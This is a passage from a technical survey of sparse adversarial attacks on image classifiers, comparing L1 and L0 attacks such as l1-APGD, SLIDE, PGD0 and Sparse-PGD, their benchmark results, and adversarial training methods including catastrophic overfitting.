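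With more computation, the Brendel and Bethge attack nearly matches l1-APGD. Croce and Hein ran it ten times per image and compared it with ten runs of l1-APGD, five using cross-entropy and five using a targeted loss, which compares the scores of the correct class and a chosen wrong class. On Croce and Hein's own model, the Brendel and Bethge attack reduced robust accuracy to 59.9% and l1-APGD reduced it to 60.3%, a difference of four images. The two attacks tied on Rice's and Madaan's models, and the Brendel and Bethge attack was also slightly stronger on one CIFAR-100 model and one ImageNet model. But it is slow on large images. A run of 100 iterations on 1,000 ImageNet images took 3,612 seconds, compared with 254 for l1-APGD, so an evaluator could run l1-APGD about 14 times in the same period.

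Most of these attacks fail against Xiao's model. ALMA and FAB barely reduced its accuracy from 79.4%, while Square Attack, which needs no gradients, reduced it to 20.2%.

### L1-AutoAttack and the overestimates it exposed

Croce and Hein combined the ten runs of l1-APGD with FAB and Square Attack into L1-AutoAttack, the L1 counterpart of the standard benchmark. An image counts as robust only if every attack fails on it. FAB and Square Attack serve mainly to guard against masked gradients. On 11 of the 12 models, they lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.3 points beyond l1-APGD alone, but on Xiao's model they lowered it from 27.2% to 16.9%.

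Croce and Hein checked L1-AutoAttack against the pooled results of EAD, ALMA, SLIDE, the Brendel and Bethge attack and a gradient-free method, which together used more than twice as much computation. The pooled robust accuracy was lower than L1-AutoAttack's on four models, by at most 0.7 points, and higher on seven.

For five models, the original papers had reported L1 robust accuracy. The middle columns below help to show where the overestimates came from.

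| Model | Reported | SLIDE, one run | l1-APGD, one run | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kim, retrained | 81.2% | 25.1% | 18.9% | 15.1% |
| Xu and Yang | 59.6% | 18.2% | 10.9% | 7.6% |
| Madaan | 55.0% | 56.1% | 54.7% | 51.9% |
| Maini, averaged loss | 54.0% | 53.8% | 50.4% | 46.8% |
| Maini, combined steps | 53.0% | 53.2% | 49.7% | 46.5% |

The most striking drop, from 59.6% to 7.6%, is weak evidence of how much projections or sparsity matter, because SLIDE, with its inexact projection and fixed number of coordinates, already accounts for 41 of the 52 points. Xu and Yang's original evaluation must have used a much weaker attack or a poor configuration. The same applies to Kim's figure, and in that case Croce and Hein also could not obtain the original model and trained a replacement with the published code.

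The last three rows better show how much the L1 choices matter in a careful evaluation. In these rows, SLIDE reproduces the reported figures to within about a point, and L1-AutoAttack lowers them by 3 to 7 points. For Maini's two models, a single run of l1-APGD accounts for about half of the reduction. The rest comes from restarts and the second loss, which could improve almost any attack.

### L1 attacks in the newer benchmarks

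l1-APGD no longer has a clear lead over other single attacks. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, compared 21 implementations of L1 attacks on five CIFAR-10 models and ten on four ImageNet models. They allowed each attack 2,000 queries per image, where a query is one forward or one backward pass through the network.

The benchmark's score, called optimality, covers all radii. For each image, the benchmark records the size of the smallest successful perturbation that any of its attacks found. These sizes give the lowest curve of robust accuracy against radius that the attacks can achieve together. An attack scores 100% if its curve matches this one, and its score falls the further its curve lies above it.

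On CIFAR-10, PDPGD came first with 93.2% and l1-APGD second with 90.9%. PDPGD is a primal-dual method, which updates the perturbation and the weight of the misclassification penalty together and handles the L1 norm by a thresholding step. On ImageNet the order was reversed, with 98.0% for l1-APGD and 97.3% for PDPGD. The CIFAR-10 scores vary considerably by model:

| Attack | Undefended | Certified defence | Stutz | Xiao | Wang |
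|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDPGD | 96% | 91% | 93% | 90% | 97% |
| l1-APGD | 96% | 83% | 89% | 91% | 97% |
| FMN | 97% | 75% | 94% | 91% | 95% |
| ALMA | 97% | 55% | 87% | 17% | 96% |
| EAD | 82% | 61% | 48% | 83% | 86% |

The certified model was trained with a method that allows a proof of robustness, and Stutz's model was trained to give low confidence to adversarial images. On the undefended model and on Wang's, which is the most conventional defence of the four, the first four attacks are within two points of one another. PDPGD ranks first largely because of its result on the certified model. ALMA fails on Xiao's defence, as it did in 2021. The other attacks' high scores on that defence are hard to interpret because the benchmark contains only gradient-based attacks and measures how close each one comes to the best of them, and masked gradients may weaken them all.

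The test also puts l1-APGD at a disadvantage, because l1-APGD needs a radius in advance. Cinà and colleagues ran it at ten radii per image to find the smallest one that worked, so each run had only about a tenth of the queries. PDPGD and FMN could use all their queries in one continuous search. Finishing so close to them is therefore a good result for l1-APGD, although its original code took about three times as long to run as PDPGD.

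Scores differed much more between implementations than between the leading attacks. Foolbox's L1 version of projected gradient descent scored 55.6%. APGD in another library, ART, scored 25.6% because by default it makes five random starts and runs out of queries before trying smaller radii. The published version, *AttackBench* (2025), recommends testing new defences with attacks beyond the usual ones and promises a continuously updated leaderboard.

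The most recent comparison, by Scionis and colleagues in July 2026, removes l1-APGD's handicap with a minimum-norm version that changes the radius during the attack. The radius shrinks towards the smallest successful perturbation so far after a success, and grows otherwise. The top-k step, the exact projection and the adaptive number of coordinates stay the same.

A greedy algorithm then divided a fixed number of queries among attacks, choosing at each stage the addition that raised average optimality most per query. For the L1 ensemble with 12,000 queries, it assigned 9,000 to the new version of l1-APGD, 2,700 to PDPGD and 300 to FMN. This is decent evidence that the step and projection from 2021 remain useful, since the algorithm could have assigned those queries to other attacks.

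On 13 models not used to build the ensemble, its average L1 optimality was 98.9%, against 97.8% for L1-AutoAttack. The advantage is small at the usual radii of 12 for CIFAR-10 and 40 for ImageNet. Across all 30 models, the ensemble equalled or beat L1-AutoAttack on 20, and its robust accuracy ranged from 2.5 points lower to 0.9 points higher than L1-AutoAttack's, with an average reduction of about 0.4 points. L1-AutoAttack often used far fewer queries, from 187 to 5,179 depending on the model, because it stops working on an image once an attack succeeds.

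A standard L1 evaluation from 2021 is therefore still quite accurate on most of these models. Longer searches do seem to help more under L1 than under L2 or L-infinity. Raising the budget from 4,000 to 12,000 queries improved the ensemble's average optimality by 1.1 points under L1, 0.7 under L2 and 0.3 under L-infinity. On one L-infinity-trained model, the larger budget lowered measured L1 robust accuracy from 7.0% to 4.4%.

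There has been less progress in ranking defences. Scionis and colleagues report that RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust models, covers only L-infinity and L2. Their benchmark adds L1 and L0. They rank models by the area under the curve of robust accuracy against radius, expressed as a percentage of the area for a hypothetical model that matches, on each image, whichever model is most robust on that image.

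An L1-trained model by Jiang and colleagues leads the CIFAR-10 ranking with 81.9%, compared with 64.1% for an L2-trained model. The model that ranks first under L-infinity is 14th of 20 under L1. Its robust accuracy is 66.7% under L-infinity at radius 8/255 but 7.8% under L1 at radius 12.

Jiang's model ranks first only among the models in the study, which omits Croce and Hein's L1-trained model. That model had 60.3% robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack in 2021, while Jiang's model has 52.0% under the same attack and radius in the 2026 test. The two groups may have used different test images, but with samples of 1,000, a gap of eight points is too large for that alone to explain.

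## Training classifiers on L1 attacks

Adversarial training runs an attack on each batch of training images, then adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. The aim is to minimise the highest loss in each image's valid set, which relies on the attack finding an image whose loss is close to that maximum.

Danskin's theorem would justify this procedure if the attack found the true maximum. The theorem implies that the gradient of the worst-case loss with respect to the parameters equals the ordinary gradient at the worst perturbation. Maini and colleagues point out that the theorem does not strictly apply, because real attacks only approximate the maximum, but adversarial training still tends to work in practice.

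A flawed attack does more harm in training than in evaluation. An evaluator who overestimates robust accuracy can run a better attack on the same model later. In training, each update lowers the loss only at the points the attack reaches, and the model can lower that loss without becoming robust, for instance by developing gradients that lead the attack to harmless images.

The training objective can even favour this outcome, as Tramèr and Boneh's MNIST models show. Under an L2 projected gradient attack, their L-infinity-trained classifier kept 78.1% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for a classifier trained on L2 attacks. When they added two other L2 attacks, one of which uses no gradients, the L-infinity-trained classifier's accuracy fell to 11.3% and the L2-trained classifier's to 71.8%. Training that used only the gradient attack would therefore not favour the model that is really robust.

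### Training runs that failed

Maini and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on L1 attacks alone. According to Croce and Hein, this caused severe gradient masking, and the model's robust accuracy at radius 12 was below 8%. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with their L1-trained model in 2020. The Brendel and Bethge attack reduced its robust accuracy to less than half of what projected gradient descent had measured. Both groups got their best L1 results by training on several norms at once.

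Croce and Hein observed such a failure during training. They trained a model on 10-step SLIDE at radius 12, with the usual 31 coordinates per step, and tested it throughout with both SLIDE and 100 iterations of l1-APGD. The model initially resisted both attacks. Around iteration 4,000, its robust accuracy fell to nearly zero under l1-APGD but stayed high under SLIDE.

This is catastrophic overfitting, in which a model remains robust to the attack used in training, even on test images, but loses nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks. An evaluator can detect ordinary overfitting by comparing the model's accuracy on training and held-out images, but will miss catastrophic overfitting without also testing a stronger attack.

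### The single-step L-infinity case

Catastrophic overfitting is known mainly from L-infinity training with a single sign step per image. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) describes models that lose their robustness within one epoch (one pass through the training data). It attributes the failure to local non-linearity, meaning that the gradient changes so much within the valid set that one step from the original image no longer reaches a point with high loss. Even a single convolutional filter can cause this non-linearity.

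Starting the step from a random point does not prevent the collapse. According to the paper, it helps mainly by making the perturbation smaller. The paper's remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that penalizes differences between gradients at different points of the valid set.

Under L-infinity, training with several attack steps usually prevents overfitting to the attack, and Mądry and colleagues used seven for their CIFAR-10 model. The L1 failure is more troubling because it occurred even with ten steps. It is also harder to notice, because Croce and Hein's collapsed model still resisted a ten-step attack, whereas a short multi-step attack exposes a model overfitted to a single sign step.

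The problem also persists under L-infinity limits. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* reports that a single-step method collapsed late in a CIFAR-100 run. The collapse did not affect the reported model, which was an earlier checkpoint selected using validation images.

### Denser steps and random sparsity

Tramèr and Boneh had already found in 2019 that when they kept SLIDE's percentile fixed during L1 training, the model overfitted and did not become robust in general. They therefore drew the percentile at random during training. They also doubled the number of steps to 20, because ten made the attack too weak.

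The resulting CIFAR-10 model had 90.8% accuracy without an attack. At its training radius of about 7.8, it had 66.2% robust accuracy under SLIDE, EAD and a gradient-free attack combined. Accuracy was 84.7% under the gradient-free attack alone, so there was no sign that masked gradients had inflated the result. Tramèr and Boneh do not report separate results for the random percentile and the extra steps.

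Croce and Hein also stopped the collapse with a denser fixed step. They raised the share of coordinates that SLIDE changes in each step from 1% to 5% (154 coordinates) and kept the ten steps. However, robust accuracy at radius 12 ended at only about 50%. They attribute this to the weaker training attack, since SLIDE also did worse in most of their evaluations when it changed more than 1% of the coordinates.

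### Training with l1-APGD

Croce and Hein got a much better result by training on ten steps of l1-APGD, without the larger starting radii. This attack also begins with 154 coordinates but can adjust the number after every step, so the model trains on perturbations from steps that vary widely in density.

They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, for 100 epochs. It had 87.1% accuracy without an attack and 59.7% robust accuracy at radius 12 under the five attacks that they pooled to check L1-AutoAttack. The next most robust model in their comparison had 51.8% under the same attacks.

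Accuracy under L1-AutoAttack, which includes l1-APGD, was 60.3%. Croce and Hein interpret the small gap as slight overfitting to the training attack. This is possible, but the gap is six images out of 1,000. Accuracy under their gradient-free Square Attack was 71.8%, well above the accuracy under the gradient attacks, which again suggests that the robustness does not come from masked gradients.

The model also compares well with Tramèr and Boneh's. It had 70.6% robust accuracy under L1-AutoAttack at radius 8, while theirs had 66.2% under older attacks at the slightly smaller radius of 7.8. Tramèr and Boneh used a larger network, but they trained it at the smaller radius, and it was more accurate on unattacked images.

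l1-APGD differs from the denser version of SLIDE in its projection and step lengths as well as its changing number of coordinates. The gain of almost ten points over that version therefore cannot be credited to adaptive sparsity alone.

### A single L2 step

Jiang and colleagues tried to make L1 training both stable and cheap. They attribute catastrophic overfitting to the coordinate descent used in existing attacks, which strongly favours sparse perturbations and can leave the model vulnerable to relatively dense ones. Their method, Fast-EG-l1, takes one step along the normalised gradient and then projects onto an L1 ball:

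δ ← P(δ + α · g/‖g‖₂), with α = √ε.

Training uses an L1 ball of radius 2ε, twice the radius used in testing. At ε = 12, the step has a Euclidean length of about 3.5. If the gradient entries were normally distributed, the step's L1 norm would be about 153, so projecting onto the ball of radius 24 would remove most of it.

Ignoring the box constraint, a step from an unperturbed image changes about 770 coordinates after this projection, compared with 31 for a SLIDE step. The changes are largest where the slopes are largest. The step therefore has the same form as the one derived earlier by penalising curvature.

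The table shows robust accuracy under AutoAttack and training time for some of the methods Jiang and colleagues compared. FGSM-RS takes a single step from a random start. NuAT was the closest competitor to Fast-EG-l1.

| Training method | CIFAR-10, radius 12 | Training time | CIFAR-100, radius 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD | 55.77% | 2.58 h | 42.18% |
| Fast-EG-l1 | 50.27% | 0.67 h | 38.03% |
| NuAT | 48.35% | 1.01 h | 36.46% |
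| GradAlign | 36.38% | 1.52 h | 33.19% |
| FGSM-RS | 36.29% | 0.76 h | 33.23% |

Fast-EG-l1 takes about a quarter as long as APGD training, but its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 5.5 points lower. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet at radius 72, it reached 46.74%, against 45.82% for NuAT. Faster training loses less accuracy under L-infinity. In a CIFAR-100 comparison reproduced in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a fast method called LIET reached 26.6% under AutoAttack, while multi-step training reached 26.9% but took three times as long.

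The enlarged training radius matters a great deal:

| Training radius | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy at radius 12 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 69.70% | 38.15% |
| 18 | 78.35% | 48.85% |
| 24 | 76.14% | 50.27% |
| 30 | 72.77% | 49.63% |
| 36 | 70.05% | 48.10% |

From radius 18 upward, accuracy without an attack falls as the training radius grows, which is usual when training against larger perturbations. The first row should show higher accuracy on unattacked images because its training radius is smaller, but both its figures are low, so this run may have been unstable. Replacing coordinate descent with an L2 step therefore does not seem to be enough by itself. By the estimate above, the projection would leave only about 430 coordinates changed at radius 12, so the larger radius also makes the perturbations denser.

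### Combining L-infinity, L2 and L1 steps

Training on several norms at once also exposes the model to dense perturbations. Tramèr and Boneh did this by running a separate attack for each norm. They then trained either on all the resulting images or only on the one with the highest loss. Maini and colleagues' multi steepest descent combines the norms within a single attack:

```
delta = 0
repeat T times:
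    g = gradient of the loss at x + delta
    for each norm p in (L-infinity, L2, L1):
        candidate_p = project_p(delta + step_p(g))
    delta = the candidate with the highest loss
return delta
```

Each iteration of the combined attack needs one gradient and three additional forward passes to compare the candidates, whereas three separate attacks would need three gradients per iteration. The combined attack can also switch norms between iterations, so an L1 step can start from a perturbation that earlier L2 steps produced.

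Switching norms partway through an attack can undo much of its progress. Maini and colleagues used radii of 0.03 under L-infinity, 0.5 under L2 and 12 under L1. Suppose the attack has moved all 3,072 coordinates by 0.03. The L1 norm is then about 92, and projecting onto the L1 ball would shrink each change to about 0.004. The L1 candidate would lose most of the attack's progress and would rarely have the highest loss. Switching is probably easier in early iterations, while the perturbation is still small enough to lie in all three balls.

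On CIFAR-10, multi steepest descent reached 47.0% robust accuracy against the three limits together, where an image counts as robust only if no attack under any of the limits succeeds. The best of the simpler combinations reached 40.6%. On MNIST, at radii of 0.3, 2.0 and 10, multi steepest descent reached 58.4% and the best simpler combination reached 42.1%.

Croce and Hein's re-evaluation lowered the CIFAR-10 model's L1 robust accuracy from the reported 53.0% to 46.5%. This also casts doubt on the combined figure of 47.0%, because robust accuracy under all three limits together cannot exceed robust accuracy under L1 alone. The true combined figure is probably several points lower, since some images that survive L1 attacks will be misclassified under L-infinity or L2 attacks.

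In the re-evaluation, multi steepest descent also has no L1 advantage over simpler mixed training. The model that Maini and colleagues trained on the average loss of three separate attacks had 46.8% L1 robust accuracy at radius 12. At radius 8 it had 60.3%, compared with 58.2% for multi steepest descent. Any advantage multi steepest descent has must come from the other two norms.

Both models use the same kind of ResNet-18 as Croce and Hein's L1-trained model, which scored 60.3% at radius 12. With a better L1 attack, training on L1 alone therefore gave about 14 points more L1 robustness than mixed training, the reverse of the earlier pattern. Mixed training remains useful for a model that must resist all three kinds of attack.

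### Is sparsity the cause?

Croce and Hein suspect that standard L1 attacks produce perturbations of nearly the same sparsity, so training never explores the rest of the valid set. They offer this as a hypothesis, not a final explanation. Jiang and colleagues give a similar account but emphasise that the perturbations are too sparse, rather than that their sparsity varies too little. The training runs allow a rough comparison of the two accounts.

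| Training attack | Coordinates per step | Steps | Radius | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maini and colleagues' L1 attack | 5 to 20, random | 50 | 12 | below 8% |
| SLIDE | 31 | 10 | 12 | near 0% |
| SLIDE, random percentile | 15 to 614, random | 20 | 7.8 | 66.2% |
| SLIDE, denser | 154 | 10 | 12 | about 50% |
| l1-APGD | 154 at first, then adaptive | 10 | 12 | 59.7% |

Overly sparse steps explain the collapse better than too little variation in the number of coordinates per step. SLIDE used a fixed number in both cases, but training collapsed with 31 coordinates and not with 154. Maini and colleagues' attack normally picks a random number between 5 and 20, so if they used it unchanged for the L1-only model, that variation did not prevent the failure. Varying the number may still improve the final robustness, as the l1-APGD result suggests.

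A weak training attack is a less convincing explanation. Croce and Hein consider SLIDE with 154 coordinates the weaker attack, yet training with it avoided the collapse. Maini and colleagues used 50 steps, which did not prevent their model's collapse, although the quality of the steps may matter more than their number. If both of Croce and Hein's SLIDE runs used the inexact projection, it cannot be the whole cause either, because only one of those runs collapsed.

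Local non-linearity is harder to rule out, because a denser step also relies on each slope over a shorter distance. Raising the number of coordinates SLIDE changes per step from 31 to 154 cuts the change in each from about 0.1 to about 0.02, which might be enough to prevent the collapse. GradAlign targets this kind of non-linearity, and it did no better than FGSM-RS in Jiang and colleagues' tests. That is some evidence against non-linearity as the explanation, but those runs used a single step, and the final accuracies do not show whether either method had collapsed.

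Complete gradient masking is unlikely in Croce and Hein's run, because l1-APGD follows gradients and still broke the model. The gradients may still have pointed a short, sparse attack in poor directions. Croce and Hein compared ten steps of SLIDE with 100 iterations of l1-APGD, so the attacks differed in both length and sparsity. Attacking the collapsed model with 100 steps of SLIDE, still using 31 coordinates, would help to separate these factors. If that attack also succeeded, the model's vulnerability would not be limited to dense perturbations.

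Capping the change to each coordinate, as Shirian and colleagues did, is another way to test whether the model has overfitted to sparse perturbations. If it has, then after the collapse the attack should succeed almost as often with a cap that forces it to spread out its changes as without one. They found that such caps weaken attacks by amounts that vary more among adversarially trained models than among standard ones, but they studied finished models and did not follow any through a collapse.

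Which coordinates a step changes could matter as well as how many. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (Zhong, Huang and Liu, 2025) traces catastrophic overfitting in training under L0 limits to single-step attacks that perturb poorly chosen locations. A sparse L1 step could have the same weakness, and it would be less likely to miss the important coordinates if it changed more of them.

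## Attacks that limit the number of changed pixels

An L1 limit often leads to sparse perturbations but does not guarantee them. At radius 12, an attacker can change 3,060 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 coordinates by one brightness level each. Other convex limits have the same weakness, because a convex set that contains every one-pixel change also contains averages of those changes, which can alter every pixel slightly.

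Shirian and colleagues showed with capped attacks that L1 attacks find fairly dense perturbations in practice. Duhme and colleagues counted the changed coordinates and found that L1 attacks generally changed more of them against adversarially trained models than against ordinary ones.

An attacker with an L0 limit may change at most k pixels, but can give each one any colour. On CIFAR-10, evaluators often set k to 20, about 2% of the image's 1,024 pixels. Such a perturbation can have an L1 norm of up to 60, which exceeds the L1 limit of 12. A perturbation within that L1 limit can also change more than 20 pixels, so neither limit contains the other.

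### Counting pixels or coordinates

In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Croce and Hein count changed pixels, as Carlini and Wagner do. Other papers count coordinates, which gives the attacker much less freedom for the same k. In *Sparse-RS* (2020), Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues attacked an L1-trained CIFAR-10 model under both rules. Its robust accuracy was 19.0% when the attack could change 24 pixels and 61.7% when it could change 24 coordinates. Reports of L0 results should therefore state whether k counts pixels or coordinates.

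### Why short steps cannot swap pixels

Once the k pixels are chosen, sign steps and clipping work as they do under an L-infinity limit, because each coordinate has its own range from 0 to 1. Choosing the pixels is the hard part. There are more than 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels out of 1,024. The valid set has one flat piece for each choice and is not convex.

Suppose the attacker may change only one pixel in a greyscale image and has already changed pixel A by 0.8. Changing pixel B instead would give a higher loss. A short step adds 0.1 to B, but the projection can keep only one change, so it keeps the larger one, at A, and resets B to its original value. The same thing happens after every short step, so the attack never switches to B. Under an L1 limit, the attack could gradually shift the perturbation from A to B.

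### The exact projection

Let x_ij be the original value of colour j in pixel i, u_ij its value after the step, and c_ij the result of clipping u_ij to the range from 0 to 1. If the projection restores pixel i, that pixel contributes the sum of (u_ij − x_ij)² over its colours to the squared distance from u. If the projection lets the pixel change, the nearest valid colour is c_i, and the contribution is the sum of (u_ij − c_ij)². Letting pixel i change therefore reduces the squared distance by

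φ_i = Σ_j [(u_ij − x_ij)² − (u_ij − c_ij)²].

The reductions for different pixels add up, so the exact projection keeps the k pixels with the largest φ_i, gives them their clipped colours and restores all the others. Croce and Hein derive this rule. If two pixels tie for last place, there are two nearest pictures, which cannot happen with a convex set.

A coordinate that moves by |a| and stays in range adds a² to φ_i. If it can move only γ < |a| before reaching the limit of its range, it adds γ(2|a| − γ). A coordinate already at 0 therefore adds nothing if the step would lower it.

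In the following example, the attacker may change one of three colour pixels.

| Pixel | Original colour | Change after the step | Squared change | φ | Squared distance from u if kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0.9, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.8, 0, 0) | 0.64 | 0.15 | 1.01 |
| B | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.91 |
| C | (0.4, 0.5, 0.6) | (0.3, 0.3, −0.3) | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.89 |

Pixel A has by far the largest raw change, but clipping to the valid range leaves only 0.1 of it. A program that ranks pixels before clipping would keep A and lose most of the step to clipping. A program that clips first but ranks single coordinates would choose B, whose red value changes by 0.5. The exact projection keeps C, because its three moderate changes count as only one changed pixel.

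### PGD0

Croce and Hein put this projection into the usual loop and called the attack PGD0. Each iteration divides the gradient by its L1 norm, multiplies it by a step length η, adds the result to the picture and projects the sum. They ran 20 iterations from each of 10 random starts.

Steps can be too short or too long. With short steps, the set of chosen pixels does not change, as in the example of A and B. With very long steps, nearly every coordinate overshoots its limit, and φ_i becomes roughly proportional to the sum of slope times room over the pixel's three colours. The projection then picks the k pixels with the largest sums and moves them to the ends of their ranges. This is the best perturbation for a linear loss, but it depends almost entirely on the latest gradient and assumes that each slope stays constant across the whole range.

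In its first tests, PGD0 was the strongest attack tested on MNIST for limits of four pixels or more. On CIFAR-10 it came close to CornerSearch, a slower attack by the same authors that needs no gradients. CornerSearch tries all eight extreme colours at every pixel, then combines the most effective single changes at random. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, PGD0 succeeded on 39.3% of pictures when allowed to change up to 100 pixels, against 64.0% for CornerSearch.

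A year later, Sparse-RS, a faster attack by Croce and colleagues that uses no gradients, beat PGD0. It starts with k random pixels in random extreme colours. Each query replaces some of them with other random pixels and keeps the new picture only if the loss has improved. The number of replaced pixels shrinks during the run. On an ImageNet ResNet-50 with 50 changed pixels, Sparse-RS reduced robust accuracy to 4.2%, and PGD0 reduced it to 18.8%. An attacker with gradients has more information, so this result suggests a flaw in how PGD0 uses them.

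### Sparse-PGD: separate variables for place and colour

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, write the perturbation as a product of two parts. The array p stores a colour change for every pixel, and the mask m is 1 for the k chosen pixels and 0 elsewhere. Behind the mask, the attack keeps a continuous score for each pixel:

```
p = random valid colour changes
s = random scores, one per pixel
m = 1 for the k pixels with the largest scores, else 0
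repeat T times:
    g  = gradient of the loss at x + m*p
    gs = (sum of g*p over the three colours) * sigmoid'(s)
    gp = g * m             # projected version
      or g * sigmoid(s)    # unprojected version
    p  = clip(x + p + alpha*sign(gp), 0, 1) - x
    s  = s + beta * gs / norm(gs)
    m  = 1 for the k largest scores, else 0
    if the picture is misclassified: stop
    if m has stayed the same for 3 iterations: draw new random s
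return m*p
```

The scores solve the problem of short steps because a pixel outside the mask keeps its progress between iterations, whereas PGD0 would erase it. Suppose pixel A has a score of 0.60 and pixel B has 0.50, and each iteration raises B's score by 0.04 more than A's. After three iterations, B overtakes A and replaces it in the mask.

Choosing the k largest scores is a step function, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives no direction for an update. Zhong and Liu therefore leave this operation out when they compute the gradient for s, and use the derivative of the sigmoid, a smooth function that rises from 0 to 1. For each pixel, this gradient estimates how much the loss would rise if the attack applied more of that pixel's stored colour change. The attack skips updating s when the gradient is almost zero, to avoid dividing by a tiny norm.

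The estimate's accuracy depends on the stored colour, which is why the attack has two versions. The projected gradient updates only the colours of the k chosen pixels. It matches the image given to the classifier, but an unchosen pixel may keep a bad colour and so never get a high score. The unprojected gradient updates the colours of all pixels. Its factor sigmoid(s) does not affect the step, because the factor is always positive and the step uses only the gradient's sign. Every colour with a nonzero slope therefore moves by the full α. Zhong and Liu describe the projected version as better at refining a choice of pixels and the unprojected one as better at exploring.

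They also tested the components one by one, on a CIFAR-10 model that Jiang and colleagues had trained against L1 attacks, with k = 20:

| Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| PGD0 without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate mask and colours, no scores | 58.0% |
| With continuous scores | 33.9% |
| With scores and random redrawing | 18.1% |

Choosing the pixels separately from their colours weakened the attack when used alone. The attack improved because the scores let small updates accumulate and were redrawn when the mask got stuck. SAIF, the Frank–Wolfe attack discussed earlier, also makes the two choices separately, and it left this model with 50.0% robust accuracy.

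### Comparison with PGD0 and Sparse-RS

Zhong and Liu attacked the whole CIFAR-10 test set with k = 20 and up to 10,000 iterations for Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS. They trained the last two models in the table on Sparse-PGD itself. The final model uses TRADES, a loss that also penalises differences between its predictions for the original and attacked pictures. The last column counts a picture as robust only if it survives Sparse-RS and both versions of Sparse-PGD, an ensemble that Zhong and Liu call sparse-AutoAttack.

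| Model trained on | PGD0 | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| L-infinity attacks (Wang) | 26.9% | 9.9% | 15.1% | 6.7% | 5.9% |
| L2 attacks (Rade) | 22.5% | 9.1% | 8.5% | 12.7% | 7.2% |
| L1 attacks (Croce) | 39.8% | 17.9% | 18.8% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| Sparse-PGD | 78.0% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
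| Sparse-PGD with TRADES | 86.1% | 84.6% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Sparse-PGD beat PGD0 on every model, even though PGD0 had ample computation. Zhong and Liu gave PGD0 300 iterations, five restarts and targeted runs for nine wrong classes. It took 750 minutes on 1,000 images, compared with 42 minutes for the projected version of Sparse-PGD.

Sparse-PGD was stronger than Sparse-RS on the L1- and L2-trained models, but Sparse-RS was stronger on the L-infinity-trained models and far stronger on models trained on Sparse-PGD. Using only gradient attacks would overestimate the fifth model's robustness by about 39 points. On most models, Sparse-PGD has a clear advantage in runs of fewer than about 1,000 iterations, although each of its iterations needs a backward pass and Sparse-RS uses only forward passes.

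### Searching for the fewest changes

PGD0 and Sparse-PGD require k to be set in advance. *Sparse and Imperceptible Adversarial Attack via a Homotopy Algorithm* (2021) argues that fixing k can make PGD0 change more pixels than necessary. Other attacks search for the smallest number of pixel changes that alters the classification. Finding this minimum is NP-hard in general, so they all approximate it.

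*SparseFool* (Modas, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2018) minimises the L1 norm as a substitute for the number of changed pixels. It first uses DeepFool, a fast L2 attack, to find a nearby point on the boundary between two classes, and treats the boundary as flat there. It then moves one coordinate at a time, starting with the one where the boundary's normal vector is largest, and goes on to the next when a coordinate reaches the end of its range. This is the filling rule for L1 steps, except that it stops at the estimated boundary instead of at a radius. If the predicted class has not changed, the attack estimates the boundary again from the new picture.

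Modas and colleagues also showed early on why attacks need to account for the valid pixel range. Their L1 version of DeepFool ignored this range and fooled an ImageNet classifier on almost every picture. Clipping the finished pictures cut the success rate to 13%, and clipping inside the loop did not help either. But SparseFool performs poorly under a strict pixel limit. In Zhong and Liu's test, the undefended model kept 17.5% robust accuracy against SparseFool, compared with 0.4% against PGD0.

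Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, replace the count by a smooth function,

δ₁²/(δ₁² + σ) + … + δ_d²/(δ_d² + σ), with σ = 0.001.

A change of 0.3 contributes 0.99 to this sum and a change of 0.01 contributes 0.09, so the sum is close to the number of changed coordinates but has a useful gradient. Each iteration takes a gradient step on the classification loss plus this sum divided by d, clips the picture, and sets every change below a threshold to zero. The threshold starts at 0.3. It rises while the classifier is wrong, which removes more changes, and falls while the classifier is right. On Croce and Hein's L1-trained model, the median perturbation changed 32 coordinates, compared with 52 for FMN.

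With 1,000 iterations and a fixed limit on coordinates, σ-zero beat PGD0, Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS in 17 of 18 configurations. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) reports a very different ranking with 10,000 iterations and a limit of 20 pixels. On nine robust CIFAR-10 models, robust accuracy was 19% to 37% under σ-zero and 5% to 14% under sparse-AutoAttack. The longer runs may favour attacks that keep exploring. Counting pixels instead of coordinates may also matter, because an attack that minimises the number of changed coordinates does not favour the remaining colour channels of a pixel it has already changed.

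### Training on sparse attacks

Croce and Hein trained the first models on PGD0 in 2019. On CIFAR-10 with 10 changed pixels, their model kept 46.0% accuracy under CornerSearch, while an L2-trained model kept 13.8%. Much of this apparent robustness later disappeared under stronger attacks. A model that Zhong and Liu trained on PGD0 with k = 20 had 56.0% robust accuracy under PGD0 but 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack, because it had learned to resist one weak attack, as in L1 training.

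Training on 20 steps of Sparse-PGD works much better, and the TRADES version reaches 61.7% robust accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack. This figure depends heavily on how many pixels the attack may change during training. Robust accuracy was 34.0% with 20 pixels, the same limit as in testing, peaked at 61.7% with 120, and fell to 55.5% with 200. The choice of gradient also matters greatly. Picking the projected or unprojected version at random for each batch gave 61.7%, while using only one of them gave 41.5% or 39.4%.

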